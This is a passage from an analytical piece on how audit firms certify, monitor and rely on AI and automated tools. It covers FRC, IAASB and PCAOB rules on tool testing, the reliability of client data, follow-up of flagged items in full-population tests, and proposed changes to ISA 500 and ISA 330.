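The firm first defines what the tool is for, since approval to find leases in contracts wouldn't cover finding refund clauses. The FRC notes that a broad definition means fewer approvals but more testing for each. The IAASB heard at its roundtables that some firms have tiers of certification. It makes sense to base the tiers on how much an audit relies on the tool's output. A tool that drafts emails needs much less testing than one that selects which contracts an auditor reads.

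The firm then tests the tool. It may also examine the tool's prompts, information sources and design, but the results on cases with known answers usually matter most. The FRC recommends testing ordinary cases, extreme ones, a varied set to expose surprises, and some that target known weaknesses. In the FRC's imaginary example of a contract tool, the firm tests separately whether the language model extracts the right clauses and whether it judges their risk correctly. The firm also includes ambiguous contracts to see whether the model refers them to a person.

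Even a large test can leave a tool's error rate on rare clauses uncertain. If a tool makes no mistakes on 300 contracts, the firm can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%, provided the contracts resemble those on real audits. But if only 15 of the 300 contain an unusual refund clause and the tool finds all 15, the firm can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 18% of such clauses. A firm that cares about rare clauses has to collect or write many contracts that contain them.

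The test results then help the firm set limits on the tool. The firm can require auditors to use prompts from a central library, fix the tool's settings, and restrict it to certain kinds of company or contract. These limits make the tool less flexible but more predictable. The FRC lists several reasons for stricter limits, including narrow testing, performance that changes with the wording of a prompt, and errors that a reviewer can't reliably see. The last reason is especially important because adding reviewers doesn't help much if none of them can see the error.

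Training covers when to use the tool, where it tends to fail and what its output means. The FRC worries that auditors using the contract tool will think they aren't responsible for contracts it hasn't selected. The firm in the example tells auditors testing the selected contracts to watch for signs that the others are riskier than expected. This safeguard is fairly weak because a contract that the tool wrongly passed may have nothing in common with those it selected.

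Many firms will want a limited release before full approval, in which a few teams try the tool and report problems. These teams often also perform the usual procedures in full. KPMG's FTSE 250 trial looks like a large version of this. Doing the work twice is expensive, but it is one of the few ways to see what the tool misses on real documents before an audit opinion depends on it.

The audit team still has duties after the firm approves a tool. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) reports that inspectors have found auditors who didn't consistently consider whether the data going into a tool were reliable and relevant, whether the procedure worked as designed, or whether the output served its purpose. A central team can do part of the work of checking the procedure in advance, but it can't know whether a particular client's data are complete or whether the output answers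 the question that matters on that audit.

Tools that audit teams build for themselves are harder to control. The IAASB thinks they should meet the same quality standards as the firm's central tools. *EY leverages AI for audit* (Cohn, 2026) reports that EY is turning its auditors into AI developers. An auditor with a coding agent can now write a matching program in an afternoon. If central approval takes two months, teams will be tempted to skip it or to describe the program as a spreadsheet. A quick review for simple programs and full certification for any that produce evidence on their own would probably work better than one slow process for all of them.

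### After release

A certified tool can change without any action by the firm, because the supplier may update the underlying language model. The FRC lists several reasons to certify a tool again: a change that materially affects performance, a materially different use, observed problems, new standards or policies, or the passage of time.

A firm can run its original test cases through the new version of a tool, but it should compare the individual answers as well as the totals. Suppose the old and new versions each get 290 of 300 contracts right. The new one may have fixed ten old mistakes and made ten new ones, perhaps all in construction contracts. Auditors trained to watch for the old mistakes would then look in the wrong places.

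Firms have done less to find out whether their tools improve audits. In June 2025 the FRC published a review of how the six largest UK firms certify automated tools, including those that use AI. It found that the firms weren't formally monitoring how the tools affected audit quality. They tended to track how often teams used a tool, which may reflect the firm's instructions rather than the tool's quality.

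Audit quality is hard to measure because a missed misstatement may come to light years later or not at all. But a firm could record how many flagged items turned out to be misstatements, how often reviewers corrected the tool, and what people found when they examined items the tool had passed. It could also compare internal inspection results for audits with and without the tool, allowing for differences between the clients. None of these measures is enough alone, but together they would give the firm a much better basis for deciding how much human review to keep.

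The FRC's 2026 guidance recommends monitoring the quality of outputs, patterns of failure and the effect on audit quality. The IAASB found that some firms now monitor tools continuously and have procedures for escalating odd behaviour, though practice varies a lot. The IAASB's guide to monitoring will be the last of its series, so firms will use agents for some time before they have it.

### Must the auditor understand how the tool works?

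A person can read the rule in a matching program to see why it passed a sale, but nobody can do this with a large language model, because its answer comes from calculations over billions of numbers. The IAASB has asked whether firms and auditors should always have to understand a tool's logic, or whether evaluating the usefulness of its outputs is sometimes enough. Participants at its roundtables favoured explainability sufficient for the tool's intended use, which leaves open how much is sufficient.

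The case for requiring auditors to understand how a tool works is that tests cover only what the testers thought of. Suppose every test contract with a refund clause came from the same law firm. The tool might have learned to recognise that firm's layout and score perfectly, then miss the same clause in another client's contracts. Someone who knew what the model was responding to would see the problem. Without that knowledge, an auditor may also be unable to tell when a client is too unusual for the tool.

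The objection is that firms already rely on judgement they can't fully explain. A manager doesn't know exactly how an experienced colleague spots an odd invoice, and judges the colleague by results. The comparison is fair but limited, because the manager can question the colleague, and one person's blind spots affect only a few audits. A language model's blind spots may affect every audit on which the firm uses it.

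The FRC leans toward testing outputs. If a firm can't examine a component's internal logic or the data used to train a model, it may still use the tool, but it may need to test more. That seems right when people can establish the correct answer independently, such as whether a contract contains a refund clause, and can try the tool on enough realistic cases. Experts may disagree about whether a management forecast is reasonable, so test scores often mean less for that kind of question and the auditor needs to do more of the reasoning.

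Asking the tool to explain its answers helps somewhat. The FRC suggests that the output could include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, with references to the information it considered. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. References are more useful because a reviewer can check them without knowing how the model works. But when the tool finds nothing in a contract, there are no references to check, so someone has to read at least some of those contracts.

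Tools from outside vendors make the problem worse, because vendors usually withhold details of how they developed a tool to protect their intellectual property. According to the IAASB's catalogue, this affects smaller firms most, because they buy a larger share of their tools, and some of their leaders avoid buying tools for fear of regulatory scrutiny. Large firms are affected too, since they generally get their language models from other companies. But they have the staff and old audit files to build large sets of test cases, which a firm with ten partners probably lacks.

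An independent assurance report on the tool can help a smaller firm, but the firm may still need its own tests, because a tool that works on American software contracts may do badly on British building contracts. Smaller firms could share test cases, with client details removed, or run the tool alongside their normal procedures for a year. They should also insist that the vendor tell them before it changes the model. A firm can manage without seeing the source code, but if it doesn't know about an update, it will keep relying on tests of a version its auditors no longer use.

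## Checking the data and documents before the tool reads them

A firm can test a matching program on thousands of cases before certifying it, but during an audit the program processes whatever files the client sends. If those files are wrong, it applies a sound rule to inaccurate records and reports that they match.

Suppose a manufacturer exports its sales ledger for the auditor, and the export leaves out a warehouse with a tenth of the year's sales. A program that looks for a delivery note behind each sale in the file can report complete agreement, even though the file is missing those sales. The program may also flag nothing if someone changes a carrier's date from 2 January to 30 December, which moves a sale into the earlier year, or if a company invents a customer, along with an order and a delivery note.

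### Why complete agreement can mislead

A match between two records is evidence that a sale happened only if a false sale would have been less likely to produce a match. In many companies, one system creates the ledger entry, the invoice and the shipping record from a single order that somebody typed in, so the three records agree even if the order is false.

The records of a false sale may even agree better than the records of a real one. Suppose, with invented percentages, that 98% of genuine sales match, because drivers sometimes write down the wrong quantity, while a false sale matches every time because one person prepared all its records. A match then raises the odds that the sale is false by about 2% (1 ÷ 0.98). Suppose the auditor instead compares the ledger with payment records straight from the bank. If 98% of genuine sales match but only 5% of false ones do, since somebody has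 to put up the money, a match cuts the odds that the sale is false to about a twentieth of what they were (0.05 ÷ 0.98). One record from outside the company can easily be stronger evidence than three from inside it.

Auditors' tools have mostly analyzed records from the company being audited. In 2023, the US members of six global audit networks told the PCAOB that all their tools for technology-assisted analysis used company data. Only about 20% of the tools also used data from third parties.

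### Outside information that passes through the client

The PCAOB had no specific rule for outside information that reaches the auditor through the company, such as bank statements and customers' orders, until it added paragraph .10A to AS 1105. The paragraph covers information that the company passes on in electronic form, and it has two steps:

1. The auditor finds out where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, including what kinds of changes the company made.
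2. The auditor either tests the information for changes and evaluates their effect, or tests the company's controls over receiving, keeping and processing it.

An auditor who tests the information itself can compare it with what the company originally received or with something obtained directly from outside. For example, the auditor could compare order data from the company's system with the purchase order the customer sent, or an interest rate with the US Treasury's own figure. The PCAOB accepts either comparison, but they aren't equally strong. Checking the data against the original order in the company's mailbox will reveal a typing error in the system. It won't reveal that somebody at the company forged the order and put it in the mailbox, whereas asking the customer probably would.

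Some changes are harmless, such as the board's example of a system that converts dates from the European format to the American one. But deleting records, or wrongly altering a customer's details, an amount or a quantity, can make the information unreliable. Even date conversion needs a quick check, because a program that reads 03/12 as 12 March instead of 3 December misdates a payment by almost nine months.

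The board's June 2023 proposal would have had auditors test the company's controls or its procedures. Commenters said that some small and medium-sized companies have no controls an auditor could test, and asked whether auditors could test the outside information directly. The board added that option and said it had never meant to require effective controls before an auditor can rely on outside information. It expects more testing when the information supports a substantive procedure than when it only helps to assess risk.

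Some commenters also pointed out that there may be no original document to compare with. When a customer's computer sends an order straight into the company's system, no paper or PDF exists. The board left its wording on original documents unchanged. For an order like this, the auditor can look for the message as the company first received it, or ask the customer for its own record of the order.

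### The request for a delay and the PCAOB's answer

Less than five months before paragraph .10A took effect, firms still had unanswered questions about it. The Center for Audit Quality (2025) wrote to the board on 23 July that some of its member firms were worried about complying in time. It asked for a one-year delay to this paragraph alone, and for either written guidance or a revised text. PCAOB staff had discussed sample cases with the firms, but only orally, which didn't help other firms or inspectors who weren't present. The letter also warned of significant unnecessary costs, but it didn't estimate them or say how many firms might miss the date.

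The PCAOB kept the date, but eight weeks after the letter it addressed the main worry in a policy statement. Auditors may skip the second step if they conclude that there is "no more than a remote possibility" that someone at the company has changed the information enough to make it unreliable. They base this conclusion on the risk of material misstatement, the importance of the information to the audit, and the results of other procedures, including the first step. If the conclusion is reasonable, the board's inspectors and enforcement staff won't treat the missing test as a breach. The auditor must still exercise due care and document the work.

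The binding text still tells the auditor to test, so the relief lasts only as long as the policy does.

Two weeks later, the PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) applied the policy to three cases.

| Information from the company | Situation | Is a separate test needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' invoices as PDFs | Many small expenses, lower risk, and the company stores the files as received | No |
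| Customer payments from a bank feed | Moderate risk, and the company's system converts the data | Yes, of the data or the controls |
| A list of tax rates | The auditor already compares the rates with the tax authorities' websites | No, because that comparison is enough |

The invoice example is the most debatable. The auditor skips the test after learning that the company doesn't alter its invoices. If the auditor learned this mainly by asking the company, the decision relies on the word of the people who would have made any alterations. The staff answer that each invoice is a tiny part of the total. That is fair when the auditor examines a few expenses, but less convincing when an AI tool reads every invoice of the year. Together, the invoices may be most of the evidence for the company's expenses, and one person with access to the folder could alter hundreds.

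### The IAASB's draft and its five attributes

The IAASB's proposed ISA 500 covers all information that an auditor intends to use as evidence, whether from the client or from outside. Auditors must currently consider whether such information is relevant and reliable. Under the draft, they would have to evaluate its relevance and reliability, according to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the AUASB, Australia's audit standard-setter.

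The draft also changes what counts as evidence. Information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it, including evaluating its relevance and reliability. A March board paper (AUASB, 2026) calls this an "input-output model". A client's bank file is an input, and loading it into a tool doesn't make it reliable. To evaluate its reliability, the auditor must either test the controls that protect the information or perform other procedures.

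The IAASB lists five attributes of reliable information. For a file of bank receipts, an auditor might turn them into these questions:

| Attribute | Question about the file |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Do the amounts, dates and payers agree with the bank's records? |
| Completeness | Does the file include every receipt from every account? |
| Authenticity | Did the data come from the bank, and has anyone tampered with them? |
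| Absence of bias | Did the client choose the accounts or months to suit itself? |
| Credibility | Is the source a real bank with a good reputation, or a payment company nobody has heard of? |

The auditor decides which of the listed attributes matter for the procedure, but must always consider accuracy and completeness for information the company produces. The international draft guidance also treats outside information as company-produced if the company has processed it into its own system. A converted bank feed would therefore count as the company's information under the draft, while the PCAOB treats it as external. Under either approach, the auditor has to find out what the conversion did to the data.

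Firms have resisted a broad duty to test. Commenting on an earlier draft, KPMG (2023) argued that an auditor can sometimes consider authenticity, credibility and bias without performing any audit procedures. The new draft partly accommodates this view by letting the auditor decide that an attribute isn't significant. But a busy team might decide that authenticity isn't significant whenever the documents look normal.

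In its consultation document *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, expects the draft to bring clearer judgements about evidence, but also more work on some audits. It expects the costs to fall more heavily on smaller practices, which have fewer specialists, but does not estimate those costs. The IAASB decided against adding specific documentation requirements to ISA 500.

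### May the auditor assume that a document is genuine?

For years, international standards allowed auditors to "accept records and documents as genuine" unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The IAASB deleted this wording when it revised ISA 240, its standard on fraud. The revision applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025). The same wording remains in the guidance to ISA 200, the standard on the auditor's overall objectives, but the IAASB now proposes to remove it.

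The Public Interest Oversight Board, which oversees the IAASB, supports the removal. PIOB (2026) cites recent scandals in which auditors failed to deal properly with falsified documents, and argues that the public expects audits to include some work on this risk. It doesn't mention documents made with AI.

Removing the old sentence may change less than it seems to, because it never allowed auditors to ignore warning signs. The main change is that auditors could previously accept a document until something looked wrong, whereas under the draft they would first ask whether authenticity matters for the procedure. If it does, they would do some work to check it even when nothing looks wrong. This is an improvement, because a competent forger tries to leave no warning signs.

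The draft guidance says that auditors needn't consider the authenticity of every record or document. In March 2026, the AUASB reported that a working draft had dropped this sentence, but it was back in the version published in August. Restoring it was sensible, since a tool may now read 200,000 documents on one audit and no team could authenticate each of them. The team can, however, check how the documents arrived. If the auditor gets a year's payment records directly from the bank, one well-protected transfer supports the authenticity of every record in the file, whereas examining a PDF closely supports only that PDF.

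### One bank file of 200,000 receipts

The PCAOB staff's second example can be scaled up to a manufacturer that receives 200,000 customer payments in a year. Its bank sends the payment details daily through an automated feed. The manufacturer's accounting system converts and stores the feed, and at year end the finance team exports the receipts and sends the file to the auditor. A program then compares every paid sale with the file and finds a receipt for each.

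The staff's example assumes a moderate risk and no fraud risk. That is milder than many real audits, because auditors normally presume a fraud risk in revenue. An auditor might carry out these checks before relying on the result:

| Check | What it would catch | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a few receipts from the bank's feed to the exported file, and find out who can edit them on the way | A manual step nobody mentioned, or a bank account missing from the feed | Secret edits by someone with access |
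| Compare the number and total of receipts with the bank statements, by account and month | A missing day, or receipts that someone added | A changed payer's name, or changes that cancel out |
| Compare selected receipts with the bank statements, line by line | A wrong amount, date or payer in those receipts | Changes to other receipts, or a forged statement |
| Test the controls over the feed, the conversion and the export | Staff who can edit receipts without approval, or a failed feed that nobody noticed | Managers who override the controls |
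| Get the statements or payment data directly from the bank | A forged statement, or an account that doesn't exist | A real payment from someone who isn't a customer |

A fault that creates little work for the team can be more dangerous than one that creates a lot. If the feed fails on one working day, about 800 receipts go missing and the program flags about 800 sales, which is a nuisance but hard to overlook. If somebody adds 40 false receipts of $90,000 each to support 40 false sales, the program flags nothing. Comparing the file's total with the bank statements would reveal the fraud, because the file would contain $3.6 million more.

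A more careful fraudster would relabel real money. For example, if the company had borrowed the $3.6 million in 40 instalments, someone could replace the lender's name with the names of 40 customers. The totals would still match all the money coming into the account. Comparing selected receipts with the statements, as the PCAOB staff do in their example, might reveal the change. But a random selection of 60 receipts has only about a 1.2% chance of including any of the 40. If the conversion had damaged 2% of the file, the same selection would have a 70% chance of including at least one error. A small random selection is therefore a reasonable way to check the software but is unlikely to catch a rare fraud, though choosing the largest receipts would help here.

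The comparison also depends on the bank statements being reliable. In the staff's example, the company downloads them from the bank's website, and the auditor has already found them reliable while auditing cash. Without that earlier work, the auditor would be comparing one file from the company with another.

If the bank can supply its own data file, the auditor should usually ask for it. The program can then compare all 200,000 receipts instead of 60, at little extra cost. It would find all 40 changed names if the bank's file shows who paid. With the file, the auditor no longer has to rely on the client's version of those payments, though getting it may take some time and require the client's permission.

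Some false sales would pass even this check. The manufacturer could pay $90,000 to a friendly company as a consulting fee and have it return the money as payment for pumps that never existed. Both payments are real, so the bank's records are accurate. To find the scheme, the auditor would have to look at who received money from the manufacturer as well as who sent money to it.

The comparison also covers only sales that customers have paid for. A file that stops on 31 December can't support a sale made in the last week of the year and paid for in February. For those sales, the auditor needs a second file that runs to the end of February, or confirmation directly from the customer.

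## Following up what the tool flags when every transaction is tested

A matching program can go through a year's sales in minutes, but people may need months to follow up the items it flags. How much of that work is useful depends on what the auditor decided before running the test and what they do when the program flags more items than expected.

### Specifying the test

A full-population test needs a precise specification, because a mistake in it affects every item. To match sales with deliveries, the auditor has to decide:

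- which sales to include, such as every invoice line that the company recorded between 1 January and 31 December
- which fields to compare, such as the quantity invoiced and the quantity the carrier signed for
- what difference to allow, such as none in the quantity and two days in the date
- how many flagged items to expect, and why

Auditors can easily skip estimating how many flags to expect, but follow-up starts from that estimate in the IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023), a set of answers to auditors' questions. If a company makes two million sales a year and usually splits about 4,000 orders across two deliveries, the auditor might expect about 4,000 flags. If the tool flags 30,000, the auditor has probably misunderstood the business or set up the test badly, and should find out which before drawing conclusions about individual sales. The IAASB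 suggests going back to what the auditor knows of the company, talking to management and re-examining the data. If the company changed its systems mid-year and some months have poor data, the auditor can separate those months and test them another way.

At this stage the IAASB calls the flagged items "outliers". They become "exceptions" once the auditor establishes that they point to a misstatement or a failed control.

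### What "100% coverage" leaves out

The program can't flag a sale that the company never recorded. Even matching from the delivery notes will miss the sale if the goods left without a note. The program can't flag an unrecorded cost either, and a company can raise its profit by leaving out a supplier's bill. Auditors usually look for missing bills by checking the payments the company makes after the year end.

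False documents that agree with one another also pass, as an invented customer's order and delivery note would.

Estimates can't be checked by matching them to a document. Say the company lets customers return goods and expects 3% of its $500 million of sales to come back, so it deducts $15 million from revenue. If 4% come back, revenue is $5 million too high, even though all two million invoices match their deliveries. A tool can analyse past returns, but somebody still has to judge whether this year's customers will return goods at the same rate as last year's.

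The IAASB adds that a test may not address managers who override controls, and that someone may have "cleansed" the data before the test. Dropping 3,000 sales because they have no customer number, for example, would remove some of the sales most worth examining. Performance materiality therefore still applies when a tool tests every item, because the auditor needs a margin for undetected misstatements.

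### Thirty thousand flags

Suppose the company's two million sales total $500 million, and the auditor sets both performance materiality and the tolerable misstatement for sales at $2 million. The matching tool flags 30,000 sales (1.5%), worth $18 million in total. Following them up at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people.

Suppose also that 2,000 of the sales are really wrong and the tool catches 1,800 of them.

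| | Wrong sales | Correct sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 28,200 | 30,000 |
| Passed | 200 | 1,969,800 | 1,970,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,998,000 | 2,000,000 |

This fairly good tool catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags only 1.4% of the correct sales. But there are 999 correct sales for every incorrect one, so only 6% of the sales it flags are errors. A reviewer would open about 16 correct sales for each error, which makes it hard to stay alert. The other 200 errors are among the sales it passes, and only separate testing of those sales could find them.

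At the start, the auditor knows only that 30,000 sales don't match and that these sales are worth nine times the tolerable misstatement, so they can't dismiss the list as too small to matter.

### Investigate, group, sample or narrow

Investigating every flagged item is the easiest choice to defend, and the obvious one when the tool flags 60. If it flags 30,000, investigating them all could take as long as the rest of the audit, and the team would spend 94% of that time on correct sales. A firm could have an AI agent open the documents behind every flag, but people would then have to review the agent's work.

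Grouping is often much faster, because long lists tend to have a few common causes. The 30,000 items might divide like this:

| Apparent cause | Flagged | Really wrong | How to test the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company split the order across two deliveries | 14,000 | 100 | Add up the deliveries for each order and compare the total with the invoice |
| The invoice counts pieces and the delivery note counts cartons | 9,000 | 0 | Check the pack sizes, then convert cartons to pieces |
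| The company invoiced one delivery twice after a software update in July | 1,500 | 1,500 | Find both invoices and learn why the billing system allowed them |
| No common cause | 5,500 | 200 | Examine the items one by one, or sample them |

A program can repeat the split-order and carton calculations on every item. The 100 split orders that still don't add up would join the 5,500 unexplained items. Examining these 5,600 items one by one would take about 930 hours, less than a fifth of the original 5,000. Testing the explanations would take some additional time.

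That testing is essential because an auditor who opened only 25 of the 14,000 split orders would have had an 84% chance of seeing none of the 100 errors, and might then have cleared the whole group. The PCAOB gives a similar example, in which differences between invoices and payments all come from exchange rates, the contracts allow for them and the company has accounted for them properly. There, too, a program could recalculate every difference from published rates. The PCAOB cautions that grouping may not suit unrelated items.

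The auditor could also sample the flagged items. The IAASB accepts this if the sample gives a reasonable basis for a conclusion about all of them. If a random 100 of the 30,000 contain six errors, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 11.5%, or 3,450 wrong sales. The average flagged sale is $600, so if the wrong sales are of average size and wrong in full, they could total $2.1 million, just over the tolerable misstatement. A sample of 300 with 18 errors lowers the upper limit to about $1.6 million and takes 50 hours.

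These figures assume the errors are scattered and similar in size. If the flagged items included 40 invented sales of $50,000 each, a random sample of 300 would have a 67% chance of missing all 40. The IAASB suggests dividing mixed items by value, or by a shared feature such as the date, into more uniform groups before sampling. An auditor who examined every flagged sale above $10,000 and sampled the rest would see all 40. Sampling estimates the total error but doesn't find most of the wrong sales, so the company would have to search for those itself before correcting them.

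Finally, the auditor can narrow the criteria and run the test again. This is right when the original test was badly designed, for example because it compared quantities counted in pieces with quantities counted in cartons. The IAASB rules out narrowing the criteria to reduce the work, to get the same number of exceptions as last year, or to hide the effect of data the auditor knows to be poor. An auditor who lacks the time should change the audit plan instead.

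Real exceptions can disappear through a series of changes that each sound reasonable. In this invented sequence, the auditor adds one rule at a time to the original test:

| Rule added | Flagged | Hours needed | Really wrong | Share of flags that are wrong | Wrong sales missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 6% | 200 |
| Ignore differences under $50 | 18,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 8% | 500 |
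| Allow seven days between invoice and delivery | 7,000 | 1,167 | 800 | 11% | 1,200 |
| Leave out customers of more than three years | 2,000 | 333 | 300 | 15% | 1,700 |

The tool seems to improve at each step because a larger share of its flags are real errors, but by the end it misses 85% of the wrong sales. If the team keeps only the last run, the manager will see 2,000 flagged items, all followed up, and nothing in the file will show that the original test caught another 1,500 errors.

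Sampling the items each new rule removes is a safeguard that takes little work. The $50 rule removes 12,000 items, 300 of them wrong. A random sample of 100 would have a 92% chance of including at least one error and would take about 17 hours to examine. For most long lists, though, the auditor should probably group the items first and then examine or sample whatever has no explanation. Unlike narrowing, grouping keeps every item on the list and makes the auditor find out why the mismatches occurred.

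### What the PCAOB requires

The 2024 amendments added three paragraphs on tests of details to AS 2301, and paragraph .10 of the standard, on responses to risk, now refers to them:

- Under paragraph .48, the auditor applies procedures that suit the objective of the test to each item selected.
- Under paragraph .49, investigating flagged items is part of the response to risk. The auditor should determine whether the items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's internal control over financial reporting.
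- Under paragraph .50, an auditor who has selected specific items should determine whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement in the rest. If so, the auditor should perform substantive procedures on that risk too.

The 1,500 double invoices show why paragraph .49 mentions controls. The company could correct the amounts in a day, but the auditor would still have to consider why the billing system did not prevent the errors.

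Paragraph .50 seems a better fit for a tool that selects risky contracts for reading than for one that tests every sale, since an auditor who tests everything hasn't selected specific items. Sales that pass the test could still be misstated. Commenters asked the PCAOB whether a full-population test that flags nothing provides enough evidence, and it declined to say, because the answer depends on the facts of each audit.

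Several commenters also asked whether auditors may sample the flagged items or must test them all. The PCAOB left this to the auditor's judgement, provided the work produces enough evidence for the purpose of the test. It considers prescribing specific procedures impracticable because situations vary so much. Its inspectors had already found auditors who hadn't properly evaluated items that such tests identified. A manager's explanation isn't enough on its own, so an auditor who is told that 14,000 mismatches are split deliveries needs evidence that they are.

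The PCAOB's final rule is looser than its 2023 proposal in one respect. The proposal covered items that meet criteria the auditor has established in a substantive procedure, while the final rule covers items in a test of details that "require further investigation". Two commenters had asked what happens when an auditor changes the analysis after running it, and the final rule doesn't specifically address that case. An auditor who narrows the criteria could therefore argue that the dropped items never required investigation. An inspector might well reject this argument, but it would have been harder to make under the proposed wording.

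AS 1105.14 requires a procedure with several purposes to achieve each of them. The PCAOB's proposal would also have required auditors to design the procedure for each purpose. Commenters objected that an analysis often proves useful in ways nobody planned, so the final rule depends on what the procedure achieved.

### Can an auditor "unsee" an exception?

The most disputed part of the IAASB's 2023 guidance is about when auditors may stop following up the exceptions a tool flags. Auditors may test all the exceptions or, "where appropriate", perform other procedures on the original population instead. They may also turn to those other procedures if they have tested exceptions and still can't reach a conclusion.

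The IAASB reported in 2025 that some audit regulators objected to the guidance, saying auditors cannot "unsee" what they have seen. They feared that auditors would take it as permission to ignore a very long list of exceptions and go back to sampling the whole population because that was quicker.

There is a reasonable case for the guidance. A badly designed test can produce thousands of flags that are little help in judging the accounts, and another procedure may provide better evidence. If running a full-population test committed auditors to 5,000 hours of follow-up, many would keep sampling 60 sales instead and would know less as a result. The guidance also requires any alternative procedure to provide sufficient evidence, and it forbids narrowing the criteria just to save time.

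But going back to an ordinary sample discards most of what the test has revealed. In the two-million-sale example, one sale in 1,000 is wrong, so a random sample of 60 from the whole population has only about a 6% chance of including an error, compared with 98% for a random sample of 60 flagged items. The auditor could draw the ordinary sample, find nothing and conclude that sales were correct, even though the flagged items on file included 1,800 errors.

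The regulators are right that the auditor has to deal with the flags, but the auditor doesn't necessarily have to open all 30,000. An auditor who spends ten hours examining 60 of them and finds that the test confused cartons with pieces has good reason to correct or replace the test. If several of the 60 are real errors, a clean sample from the whole population doesn't cancel them out. The guidance would be much safer if it required auditors to explain the exceptions before turning to another procedure.

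The IAASB gave the issue high priority and included it in the project that led to the August 2026 drafts. The drafts keep the requirements general, and their guidance on technological tools is in an appendix to ISA 500, according to the AUASB. The 2023 guidance was never binding, so an auditor who relies on it to abandon a list of exceptions has little protection if an inspector disagrees.

### Risk assessment, test of controls or substantive procedure

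How an auditor must treat a flagged item depends on what the test was for.

| Purpose of the test | What a flagged item may indicate | Typical follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A risk the auditor hadn't recognised | Find out what it means for the risk, without necessarily examining every item |
| Test of controls | A safeguard that failed, even if the amount is right | Find out why it failed and whether the auditor can still rely on it |
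| Test of details | A wrong amount, date or other detail | Determine the misstatement |
| Substantive analytical procedure | A total too far from what the auditor expected | Investigate the difference |

Suppose the credit manager never approved a sale, but the customer received the goods and paid the right price. The missing approval is a failure in a test of controls, even though the sale may not be a misstatement in a test of details.

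The IAASB illustrates risk assessment with a chart of monthly sales by product. Sales in some months are higher than the auditor expected, and the sales director explains that a new bonus plan rewarded sales of certain products. The auditor compares the plan with the peaks and concludes that the risk of fictitious sales has risen. The auditor doesn't need to examine every sale in those months yet, because the chart was meant to show where the risks were, but has to look for fictitious sales in the later substantive tests.

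Calling the two-million-sale match a risk assessment could therefore save most of the 5,000 hours, which gives auditors an incentive to change the label after seeing the results. If they do, they can no longer count the match as substantive evidence, and they have also learned that sales are riskier than they thought, so an honest change of label should usually lead to more work elsewhere.

Whether a procedure counts as a test of details or an analytical procedure also determines whether the audit meets the minimum requirements, since the PCAOB requires tests of details for a significant risk. Some tools are hard to classify. A program might predict the amount of each sale from price lists and quantities shipped, add up the predictions and compare the result with recorded revenue. It works on individual sales, like a test of details, but compares a total with an expectation, like an analytical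 procedure.

Some commenters suggested that the PCAOB should judge the evidence a procedure provides rather than describe categories of procedures. The board kept the categories, partly because neither its research nor the commenters had produced an example of a substantive analytical procedure that was enough by itself for a significant risk. That is a good reason for caution, though a tool that predicts every sale from reliable outside data might eventually be such an example. The PCAOB had a separate project on these procedures in 2024, but that project isn't among the five standard-setting projects the board now lists.

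Outside the United States, the IAASB has heard that uncertainty over how to classify procedures discourages auditors from using technology. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Materials* help auditors decide whether one procedure can both assess risk and respond to it, but some auditors want such advice in the standards themselves. The IAASB's new draft of ISA 330 partly addresses this. Its definition of substantive procedures would "include" tests of details and substantive analytical procedures, whereas the current one "comprises" them. AUASB's summary explains that the change is meant to leave room for new techniques.

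### Ending the test of every material balance

Paragraph 18 of the current ISA 330 requires substantive procedures for every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, however low the auditor thinks the risk is. The IAASB proposes to remove this requirement, but auditors would still perform substantive procedures in response to the risks they identified. According to the AUASB, they would also have to evaluate at the end whether their procedures had produced enough evidence.

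The main argument for the change is that auditors now assess risk more rigorously under ISA 315, which the IAASB revised in 2019. A company may have $4 million of prepaid rent under a fixed lease, with almost no chance that the figure is materially wrong, and testing it leaves auditors less time for the returns estimate. The XRB expects the drafts as a whole to make audit work more focused and consistent, but also expects auditors to spend more time documenting why they did no substantive work on a material item.

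However, the requirement also protects against a mistaken risk assessment, which matters more when a tool helps make the assessment. If a tool wrongly reports that nothing in an account is unusual, the auditor may identify no risk there and do no substantive work that could reveal the mistake. Full-population tests also weaken the argument about time, because a basic test of a simple account may now take an hour. The case for keeping some minimum work on every material balance therefore looks stronger than when people did all the work by hand.

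The IAASB considered keeping or modifying paragraph 18 before proposing to remove it. The PIOB urged the IAASB to explain its intentions openly and to consider the views of regulators and others. The IAASB is also surveying investors and lenders about balances that are "material but not significant". The survey closes on 15 December 2026.

### Relying on tests of controls alone

Auditors already have to test controls in some cases. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 330* (2017), the UK version of the current standard, they do so when they plan to rely on the controls or when substantive procedures alone can't provide enough evidence. The draft would explicitly allow auditors to respond to some risks with tests of controls and nothing else. The AUASB lists three conditions:

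- the inherent risk, meaning the risk before considering any controls, isn't at the higher end of the range
- the risk isn't a significant one
- the controls reduce the risk to an acceptably low level

The two million sales would rarely qualify, because auditors normally presume a fraud risk in revenue, but depreciation on 50,000 shop fittings might. A tool could recalculate all 50,000 amounts, but if staff had entered the wrong purchase dates, it would repeat their errors. Testing the controls over data entry could reveal the problem. The PIOB welcomes more work on controls because substantive testing has its own limits.

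It also asks for more discussion with regulators about auditors who rely too much on technological tools or on a company's general IT controls, and it notes that a control-based approach is sometimes impracticable or inefficient. Companies' own use of AI adds a difficulty because an AI system may behave differently after an update, whereas a fixed billing rule that works in March will still work in October unless someone changes it. The draft ISA 330 includes guidance on how emerging technologies affect the consistency of automated controls.

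In the depreciation example, doing both tests would cost the auditor little more than doing one. Allowing tests of controls alone makes most sense where a substantive test would be expensive or would add little evidence, but the draft's conditions don't include cost.

### Capping the difference left uninvestigated

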